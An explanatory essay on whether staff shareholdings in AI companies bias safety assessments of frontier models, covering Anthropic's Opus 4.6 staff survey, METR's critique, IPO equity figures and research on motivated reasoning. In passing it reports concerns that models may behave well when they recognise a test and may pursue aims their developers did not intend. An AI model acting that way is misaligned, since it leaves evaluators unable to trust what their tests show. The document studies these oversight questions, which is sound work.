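# Whether financial stakes in an AI company bias its staff's safety assessments

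## Who judges whether a model is safe, and what a conflict of interest is

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they sell access to it. A safety assessment is a judgement, based on those tests and other evidence, of how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. Most of the people who make these assessments work for the company, and many own part of it. If they find a model too dangerous to release on schedule, both they and the company may lose money.

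Suppose an engineer holds shares in her employer. Under the company's written policy, a model that can do the work of a junior researcher must meet extra requirements, which could delay its launch. A colleague asks her whether the new model can do that work. She has used it for a few weeks and isn't sure, because it finishes some week-long jobs in a day and botches others.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked sixteen of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to Claude Opus 4.6's tools and surrounding software would probably make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic explained in the model's system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) that it relied mainly on this survey because most of its automated tests for this ability had become too easy for the model. Eleven people thought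 the model was unlikely to become such a replacement, three thought it likely, and two thought it already was one. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views, then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold, and released it on that basis.

A different verdict would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had found and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic chose to write such a report anyway and published it shortly after the launch. Nothing in this episode shows that money influenced anyone, but the verdict depended a good deal on what a few employees thought and how other employees interpreted their answers.

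### The people and the decisions

Several stages of review separate survey respondents from the final decision about a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out the process. Subject-matter experts inside the company assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. For Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, the critics included an internal Stress-Testing Team that could read the passages cut from the public version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The board, and a trust with some powers of oversight, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both bodies must approve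 in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway.

OpenAI divides the work similarly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

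Outside evaluators test models or review the developer's reasoning. They include the nonprofit METR, the company Apollo Research and government bodies in Britain and the United States. They often have to work quickly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of that model, and that Apollo did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment. The developer considers the evaluators' findings but makes the decision itself.

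The consequences of a safety finding vary widely. OpenAI's rule is to withhold a model that reaches its "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks; at "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that when OpenAI's models reached the critical level for cyberattacks in August 2026, the consequences included paused training, 20% more computing overhead during development and the prospect of longer release cycles. In the same month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", but Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that it did not slow development broadly in response. An assessor's finding may therefore delay a model by months or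 only change the wording of a risk estimate, and the assessor may not know in advance which.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The definition of a conflict of interest that best fits the people who judge a model's safety comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993), laid the groundwork. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on it in 2009, defining a conflict of interest in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one.

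The primary interest is the purpose of the job. For a doctor, it is the patient's welfare. For someone assessing an AI model, it is judging the danger correctly, on behalf of everyone the model might harm. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules tend to focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than the wish for recognition, not because it corrupts more. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) sets a slightly stricter standard than the committee did. It requires the risk to be substantial and the belief in it to be reasonable, which excludes far-fetched suspicions.

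A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation, while bias is a systematic error in one direction in their judgements, which they may neither intend nor notice. The engineer with shares has a conflict as soon as her colleague asks the question. Whether she is biased depends on how her answers to many such questions compare with what the evidence warranted. Dishonesty is different from both, because a dishonest assessor believes the model is dangerous and writes that it is not. An executive who says openly that a model is risky but the revenue is worth it has not misjudged the risk. People may find that preference appalling, but they can see it and argue with it. The worry about shares is mostly that the preference affects the risk estimate itself, where nobody can see it.

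The Institute of Medicine committee distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties compete and neither clearly comes first. Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if careful developers pause while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Taken at face value, that is a dispute about which course is safer, so it belongs with conflicts of obligation. However, the argument also favours the course that shareholders would like. It may be right, but a person who owns shares could find it convincing because of its merits or because of their financial stake, and an onlooker cannot tell which.

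Suppose the engineer correctly answers that the model has not crossed the threshold. She still had a conflict of interest. The committee considered the usual objection from professionals, that others should judge their decisions and not their finances, and gave several answers. Most people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it is sound, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the person who decided. Investigating an individual's motives is also intrusive and rarely settles anything. Under this definition, finding a conflict proves very little. It is a reason to check the judgement or change the arrangement, but not a reason to think the judgement is wrong.

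Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee and Thompson both measure by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely the more the secondary interest is worth relative to the person's normal income, the longer and closer the relationship, and the more discretion the person has. The harm depends on what is at risk, how many people a bad decision would affect, and how accountable the decision-maker is. Thompson therefore rates a laboratory technician's conflict as generally less severe than that of the scientist running the trial. By the same reasoning, one of sixteen survey respondents has a less severe conflict than the officer who interprets the survey, even if both own the same number of shares.

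### The argument about shares

People who worry about equity in AI companies rarely spell out their reasoning in full. It needs four premises:

1. Assessors hold large stakes in the companies whose models they assess.
2. Safety assessments leave room for judgement.
3. People with a stake tend to resolve ambiguity in its favour.
4. Existing safeguards, such as disclosure and outside review, do not cancel the effect.

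If all four claims hold, assessments will tend to understate danger even when everyone involved is honest. Existing records show whether the stakes are large. Psychology and the experience of other professions provide evidence on whether people tend to favour their own side. The companies' own documents can largely settle whether the assessments leave room for judgement.

### How much room there is for judgement

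An assessor's shares could matter because deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold takes judgment. If the threshold could be measured clearly, the shares would hardly matter, short of fraud. When Anthropic announced a rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of evaluation could not yet give decisive answers.

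Assessors first exercise discretion when they choose a test. Once the automated tests had stopped being informative, Anthropic had to decide whom to survey. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time it included people from general research channels and maintenance roles, reasoning that power users might give a distorted picture because their work is unusually easy to automate. It also conceded that people without much experience of a model have trouble forming an informed opinion of it. Both considerations are sensible. The new sample gave lower estimates than the earlier ones of how much the model speeds up work, and no rule had established in advance which sample was right.

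Results also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. In one exercise, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a piece of low-level code. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its attempts, the best result was 190 times faster. With an experimental scaffold, it was 427 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold gain with about forty hours of expert work, so the choice of scaffold determined whether the model reached that mark. Testers can put in too little effort without intending to. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low.

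Test results still need interpretation. Volunteers planning virology work scored 0.52 on average with Opus 4.6 and 0.61 with the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.6 group had three days for the task and the other group had four, so the lower score may not mean that Opus 4.6 is less dangerous. Tests of a model's intentions are harder to interpret, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report, METR's main disagreement was that such awareness might have weakened the results Anthropic relied on.

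The staff survey has received the closest outside scrutiny. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR pointed out that the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "<50% chance", so people who put the odds at 2% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. Anthropic had labelled the key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which METR thought might nudge people towards low answers. Anthropic had also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR had seen only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, so METR considered the "none of the participants" result inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

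METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of trouble. A preference could have influenced Anthropic's reasoning unnoticed at several points, though METR did not suggest that one had.

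The thresholds themselves also change. Company insiders propose the changes, and the board approves them. For Opus 4.6, the relevant threshold was the work of an entry-level researcher. In the July 2026 policy, the threshold for automated AI research is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. This is close to the higher of two earlier thresholds. Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "plausibly" due to automation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the new wording on AI research acceptable but worried that a revised threshold for biological weapons had become too narrow. He expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that looked harmless, a company would change the threshold or find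 some way to ignore it. He also expected companies to act on an obvious danger that no threshold captured.

Anthropic did not set in advance how many "yes" answers would determine the verdict; it used the survey to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" with an unclear margin, and in its update log called the assessments needed to rule out the threshold "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz objected that if staff think a model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold, they have not ruled it out at all, though he still thought Anthropic was right to release the model.

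The difficulty extends beyond one company or one threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, surveyed the field in September 2026 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She described the science of loss-of-control risk (the risk that AI systems escape or overturn human control) as nascent, "to put it generously". No settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to undermine its overseers. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Most of the companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra recommends that companies and outside investigators publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that readers can judge it for themselves. She has an interest of her own, as METR carries out investigations of the kind she recommends,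 but her description of the science matches what Anthropic concedes about itself.

The second premise looks secure for loss of control and automated research, but less secure where a test has a clear cut-off. In the virology trial, plans made with Opus 4.6 contained 6.6 critical errors on average, while Anthropic's threshold for concern was fewer than about 1.8. That gap is too large for wishful interpretation to plausibly change the conclusion. Ambiguity also doesn't by itself favor either conclusion. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greed alone drove the decision.

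Cotra expects incentives to matter. She argues that scientists outside the companies would also suffer from a loss of control but would profit far less than company staff from faster development, and that standards those scientists helped write would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. She offers no data for this, and the strength of her argument depends first on how much employees stand to gain.

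## How much staff stand to gain or lose from a safety finding

Until November 2026 Anthropic's shares had no public price, so outsiders could only guess how much its staff stood to gain from its success. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. The filings for the offering give the founders' holdings almost to the share and a total for the staff, so we can estimate how much a safety finding might cost the person who makes it.

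### How AI companies pay in shares

Equity pay mostly takes two forms. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price the company sets on the day of the grant, so it gains value only as the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself. Both normally vest in instalments over several years, and each instalment is the employee's to keep once it vests. An employee who leaves early forfeits the unvested portion, and OpenAI's former exit agreements put even vested equity at risk.

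Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff usually wait for the company to arrange a sale to investors. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock pay that year at about $1.5 million per employee. Some Anthropic employees also sold shares privately before the public offering, according to AskHoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

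Several years of such awards can make an employee rich if the company grows. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) values the total at $232 billion at $83 a share, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

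That average overstates what a typical employee has. The total probably includes awards to people who have left, and early hires own much of it. Cameron cites a model-based estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. If that estimate is roughly right, the median employee holds about $10 million. Nobody outside the company knows how much the people who run its safety tests hold, because the filing does not break the total down by job.

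The founders' holdings are much clearer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the filing that each of the seven owned about 240 million shares before the offering, or roughly 1.4% of the company. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who shares the final say on risk assessments. Each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. That was less than 2% of each founder's holding.

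### When staff can sell

Insiders usually sign a lock-up agreement before an offering, which bars them from selling for a set period so that heavy selling does not push the price down. Anthropic allowed staff other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and Fore reports that another 35% becomes eligible after the company publishes its 2026 results. The first batch came to as many as 315 million shares, though MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that it was too early to tell how many staff had sold. More shares become eligible after each earnings report over the next year.

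An assessor who wanted to sell her shares before judging a model in December 2026 therefore could not have sold most of them. Anthropic may restrict sales further. AskFuzz's *anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post ipo*, citing a report by The Information, describes discussions about making all employees sell on schedules fixed in advance. Companies normally reserve such schedules for top executives and some finance and legal staff. No decision was known. A fixed schedule would stop an assessor from selling just before an alarming finding became public, but she would still own the unsold shares while making the finding.

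The price moved a lot in the meantime. Shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17 and ended the next day at $88.30. Within a week they had fallen below $83, according to Thomas Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), by 4 December they stood about 45% above the offer price, which works out at roughly $120.

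### A hypothetical finding and its price

Suppose an Anthropic employee holds 50,000 shares and has no other stake in the company. Her shares are worth $4.15 million at the offer price and about $6.0 million at the early December price, which is a fairly modest holding for an employee there, by the estimates above. She reports that a new model is more dangerous than her colleagues thought, and Anthropic delays the launch. If the share price then falls 5% from its December level, she loses about $300,000.

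If her finding has only a 10% chance of changing the decision, her expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is about $30,000. The table repeats the calculation for a founder-sized holding. All the figures are hypothetical and ignore tax, which would reduce both the loss and the gain.

| Holding | Share price | Value | Loss if the price falls 5% | Expected loss at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
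| 50,000 shares | $83 | $4.15 million | $208,000 | $21,000 |
| 50,000 shares | about $120 | $6.0 million | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| 240 million shares | $83 | $19.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $100 million |
| 240 million shares | about $120 | $28.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $144 million |

The 5% fall is a guess, but not a wild one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that prediction markets implied a drop of about 4% in Anthropic's value when its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 disappointed investors. A safety finding that briefly delayed one model might lower the company's value by less than a weak quarter would, while one that stopped a whole line of models could lower it by far more.

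Investors might welcome some safety findings. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's business plan depends on models that help build their successors, and the company concedes that rivals will win if it fails at this. A finding that a model can do a junior researcher's job means that the model has crossed a safety threshold, but also that the plan is working, so the shares could rise. A finding that a model deceives its operators contains no such good news for investors. The usual assumption that bad safety news costs shareholders money is therefore more reliable for findings about a model's behaviour than for findings about its abilities.

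It is harder to say how much the money matters to each person. The founder in the table loses nearly 5,000 times as much as the employee, but both lose 5% of their holding. A founder who has just taken $280 million in cash will live comfortably whatever happens to the rest. For the employee, $300,000 might be a large part of the price of a house. But her shares lost almost four times that much between the opening trade on 19 November and the close the next day, for reasons unrelated to her work. She may be used to such swings, although reporting a safety problem would mean causing the loss herself.

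One Anthropic employee wrote when he joined that he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose value, though he acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. That seems sensible, since a person who has already planned how to spend the money will find a 5% fall much more painful.

Options with a high purchase price can make the stake larger than the example suggests, because they magnify any change in the share price. Investors in Anthropic's last private round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, as Lichtenberg reports. An employee with a hypothetical option to buy at that price could make about $61 a share in early December, and a 5% fall in the share price would cut that gain by a tenth. The gain on an option to buy at $2.91 would fall by almost the same percentage as the share price.

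An employee who loses her job over a safety finding would also lose her unvested shares. If 20,000 of her 50,000 shares have not yet vested, she would lose about $2.4 million, eight times what she loses from the fall in price. She might reasonably worry more about her manager's reaction to the finding than about its effect on the share price. This risk is no smaller when the finding is unlikely to change the decision, because it can annoy her colleagues even if it doesn't persuade them.

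In the example, the financial pressure is greatest on a founder who makes the final decision. The founder owns far more shares than an ordinary assessor and directly determines whether the launch goes ahead.

### The difference at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing. Suppose the AI business accounts for a fifth of Alphabet's value, and a delayed model makes that business worth 5% less. Alphabet's shares would then fall by 1%, and an employee with $6 million of them would lose $60,000, compared with $300,000 if the same amount were in a company that only did AI. The one-fifth figure is invented, and the gap narrows as investors attribute more of Alphabet's value to AI.

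Alphabet's shares have also traded publicly for many years, so its staff can more easily sell vested shares and invest the money elsewhere. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez values Google's and Amazon's stakes together at about $316 billion. If a delay at Google DeepMind sent customers to Anthropic, Alphabet's shareholders would recover a little of the loss through Google's stake.

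The argument that owning shares biases safety assessments applies less to Google DeepMind than to a company that sells little besides AI, because Google DeepMind's staff have a smaller financial stake in each model. Their assessments may still be no less biased, since their careers, bonuses and colleagues could also influence them.

### Whether a pledge to charity ends the conflict

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, so it may seem odd to worry that wanting more money would bias their safety assessments.

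Even a founder who gave away 80% of 240 million shares would still own 48 million, worth about $5.8 billion at the December price, and would lose about $290 million in the hypothetical 5% fall. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients still open. Giving the shares away would not reduce a founder's influence either, because a founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the offering to retain a say over the special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

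Even a binding pledge would leave a founder with a stake, because donors care what happens to their donations. The same 5% fall would cost a founder's chosen causes more than $1.1 billion. A founder who believes that this money would save lives could mind the loss more than someone who wanted to spend it on themselves. The motive is honourable, but it still gives the founder a reason to hope that the model is safe to sell, and that hope can lead an assessor to misread evidence as easily as greed can.

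Completed gifts reduce a donor's financial stake more than pledges do. Amodei is listed as having moved about 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Lichtenberg notes that Amodei still votes those shares but no longer owns them. He can't get rich from them, but the amount available to charity still depends on Anthropic's value until the funds sell. To end the financial interest completely, a donor would need to give the shares away irrevocably and the recipient would need to sell them.

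Ordinary employees make pledges too, and Anthropic matches them. One employee, who has made a legally binding pledge of half his equity, has written that relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity, and later staff get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter.

Donation matching can increase an employee's conflict of interest. Suppose the employee with 50,000 shares pledges 25,000 of them, and Anthropic matches the gift three to one in shares. Charities stand to receive 100,000 shares, and she keeps 25,000. A 5% fall from the December price would cost her $150,000 and the charities about $600,000. If she cares about the charities' money as much as her own, the pledge has raised the loss that matters to her from $300,000 to $750,000.

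The same employee accepts that pledged money is a source of bias, but argues that his own shares add very little to it. His colleagues hold vastly more equity than he does and want to fund similar causes. If he gave up all his shares, he would still have about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. He also thinks his social and professional surroundings distort his views far more than his equity does.

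He's probably right about the altruistic motive. A person who mostly wants to see certain causes funded gains little independence by giving up one small holding. The argument does not cover shares that people intend to keep, and many staff may have made no pledge to donate. If assessors care about what their colleagues will donate, then removing the assessors' own shares, for example by paying them in cash instead, leaves much of the conflict in place. People outside the company who hope to receive the donations have a similar conflict.

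### Whether shareholders fear accidents

Equity might also make people more careful. A delayed launch costs shareholders a few per cent of the value of their shares, but a disaster could destroy the company, and an employee with $6.0 million in shares has a strong financial reason to avoid that. On this view, the people who judge a model's safety should own part of the company.

Owning shares gives an employee a financial reason to favor caution when the danger is large enough. Suppose she holds $6 million in shares, releasing a model carries a 10% chance of an accident that makes them worthless, and delaying it removes that risk but lowers the share price by 5%. She expects to lose $600,000 if the company releases the model and $300,000 if it delays, so she is better off financially with a delay. If the chance of an accident is only 2%, her expected loss from a release falls to $120,000,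 and she is better off with a release. The two options break even at 5%, where the chance of an accident equals the percentage drop in the share price from delaying.

Other people would want her to stop well before the risk reached 5%. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what their shares are worth but do not have to pay the company's debts or damages themselves. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering, according to MarketWatch, so it was worth about $1.6 trillion at the December price. Delay costs shareholders about $81 billion. If the accident would destroy the company and also do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, then counting everybody's losses, the delay is worth its cost whenever the chance of the accident exceeds about 0.7%.

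So between 0.7% and 5%, a person who considered only her shares would release a model that the world should want her to hold back. The exact range depends on invented numbers, and it would be narrower if the calculation included what customers lose while they wait for a useful model. But some such range exists whenever outsiders bear much of the harm, and it widens as the damage grows. It could be very wide for the catastrophes that safety assessments are mainly about.

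The range is wider still if the company survives the accident. For example, someone might use a model to plan a cyberattack that investigators never trace to the developer. None of the victims' losses would then fall on shareholders.

Anthropic's legal form addresses part of this problem. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This duty does not change what an employee's own shares will be worth after an accident. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust that elects most of the board is meant to have "financially disinterested" trustees, which suggests that the company sees some value in overseers who own no shares. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and most of those people own shares.

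How much staff fear accidents also depends on how long they expect to hold their shares. If a model's dangers take two years to emerge, an employee who sells within one has passed the financial risk to the buyer. Staff have good reasons to sell early. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, fell sharply in the six months after its offering, which hurt employees who had held on.

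Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Longer lock-ups would make staff worry more about what happens later, and would also force assessors to keep their stake through more assessments. The founders, who have kept nearly all of their shares, have more to lose than most of their staff if a disaster unfolds slowly.

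Equity makes no difference to how much people fear the worst outcomes. An employee who thinks a model might kill everyone already has the strongest possible reason to stop it, and owning $6.0 million in shares doesn't strengthen that reason. But she could still lose money on those shares if the model is delayed.

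## How an interest can change an honest person's judgement

The calculations about share prices assume that an employee knows how dangerous the model is and considers what a delay would cost her. Most assessors probably never make that calculation, and an honest one would refuse to act on it. But owning shares could still change an honest assessor's answer if it makes the model look safer to her than it is. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion they want, usually without noticing.

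### How motivated reasoning works

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed a large body of experiments and argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept it only if they succeed. But wanting the conclusion affects how they build the case. Because they end up with real reasons, often good ones, they feel objective.

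An interest can influence which memories come to mind. In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. Students who had come to admire introversion recalled more introverted moments, and were more likely to recall them first. The engineer whose colleague asked about the new model has seen it both succeed and fail. If she hopes that it falls short of a junior researcher, she may think of the failures first and feel that she has answered from experience. Kunda suspected that a wish might affect only which question people ask themselves. Someone who hopes that a model is safe asks "Is it safe?", and people tend to look for examples that fit the question. A team planning its tests could make the same mistake.

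People also demand more of unwelcome evidence. Kunda gave participants an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, so the heavy consumers' doubts probably didn't come from knowing more about caffeine. When a safety test produces an alarming score, people ask whether the grading software has a bug or whether the model saw the answers in training. These are good questions, but an assessor who hopes for a low score may ask them only about high ones. Whatever its reason, Anthropic checked one-sidedly in this way when it followed up with only the five survey respondents whose answers implied more risk.

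Finally, people stop looking once the answer suits them. Decision Science News describes an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. Those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in search of something nice to say. Testers of AI models constantly have to decide when to stop, since they can always try another prompt or a better scaffold.

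A made-up example shows how much it can matter when an assessor stops testing. A model is over a danger threshold, and a test detects this 80% of the time. An assessor who runs the test once misses the danger 20% of the time. If she repeats the test after an alarming result, in case something went wrong, and trusts the second run, she misses it 36% of the time: 20% on the first run and another 16% (0.8 × 0.2) on the second. If she also repeats a second alarming result and trusts the third run, she misses it 49% of the time. She hasn't faked anything, and the repeats also catch false alarms, but she misses the danger more often because she never repeats a reassuring result.

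An interest can sway people's judgement only as far as the conclusion still seems plausible to them. In another caffeine experiment, participants who disliked a study's conclusion rated its methods as less sound, but they could still tell its stronger points from its weaker ones. An assessor's hopes should therefore affect a judgement like the staff survey much more than a test with a clear cut-off, like the virology trial.

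Kunda conceded that most of the evidence for biased memory search was indirect, and that several of the experiments had another possible explanation. A person with good reason to think something is harmless should look harder at a surprising result. Company staff know their models better than almost anyone, so their doubts about an alarming score may come from knowledge rather than hope.

### Experiments that give people an interest

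Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the interest at random, so that people on both sides start with the same knowledge on average. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did so in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants played the plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Everyone read the same documents, privately guessed what a judge would award, and then tried to settle. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the documents, and the other half afterwards.

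In an experiment described in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), pairs of participants read about a lawsuit, guessed what the judge would award, and tried to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. When participants knew their side before reading, plaintiffs guessed about $18,600 more than defendants on average, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same money at stake when they guessed, so much of the bias must have arisen during the reading. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute it to selective evaluation of the information.

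An employee with shares is like the people who knew their side in advance, because she usually gets her first shares long before she sees the test results. Telling her to be objective may come too late if it happens only when she writes up her findings. Kunda reports that people who expect to justify their judgements make fewer errors, but only if they learn of this before they see the evidence. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, telling people to be unbiased did little, but asking them how they would have rated a study with the opposite result removed the double standard.

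Plaintiffs are supposed to want money, so the lawsuit experiment doesn't show whether someone whose job is to be neutral would be biased in the same way. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment closer to that case. Its 112 participants worked in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value. Only the experimenters would see this estimate, and an adviser earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

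The advisers had a reason to be accurate at that point and nothing to gain from slanting the figure, so they apparently believed it. They knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some advisers received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for further business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates, which is a problem for the argument about shares. In a follow-up experiment every adviser had a fixed fee, and having a client was still enough to make the two sides disagree, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. But the first experiment is a poor guide to the effect of large sums, because it had only about nine advisers for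 each combination of client and pay, and an adviser on commission gained 50 cents for every $1 million improvement in the client's price.

Moore and colleagues also tested 139 working auditors, who read five ambiguous accounting problems. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, while those who imagined working for an outside investor approved them 21% of the time. The gap is modest, but these auditors were on their guard because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The experiment can't show which group was nearer the truth, since those who imagined working for the investor may have been too strict.

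The closest parallel to safety assessment comes from forensic psychology, where experts judge how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard instruments. The researchers deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution, and others into believing they were working for the defence. In real cases, lawyers seek out experts they think will support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, so a study of court records could not separate the effect of working for one side from the lawyers' choice of expert.

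Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The difference reached 0.85 standard deviations on the PCL-R, which asks the expert to judge traits such as lack of remorse. With a gap of that size, the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts do. The largest difference on the Static-99R, which mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions, was about half as big.

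Asking staff whether a model could replace a researcher is more like scoring the PCL-R, which relies more on judgement, while counting errors in virology plans is more like scoring the Static-99R, which has more fixed rules. By analogy, fixed scoring rules should make safety assessments harder to bias, though not immune. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high or the defence's too low. It also didn't test the effect of ownership, since nobody's pay depended on the scores.

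Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that this did little to change how they saw themselves. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, summed up the profession's attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". An AI company that asks its assessors whether their shares affect their judgement should expect sincere denials and give them little weight.

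### How small accommodations add up

Each of these experiments lasted a few hours or days, while an employee may judge one model after another for years. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the process by which an honest auditor could end up covering for a client without ever deciding to. In the first year, she lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly over the edge, and objecting would mean admitting that she should have objected before. In the third year she accepts a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, she and the client are hiding what they did.

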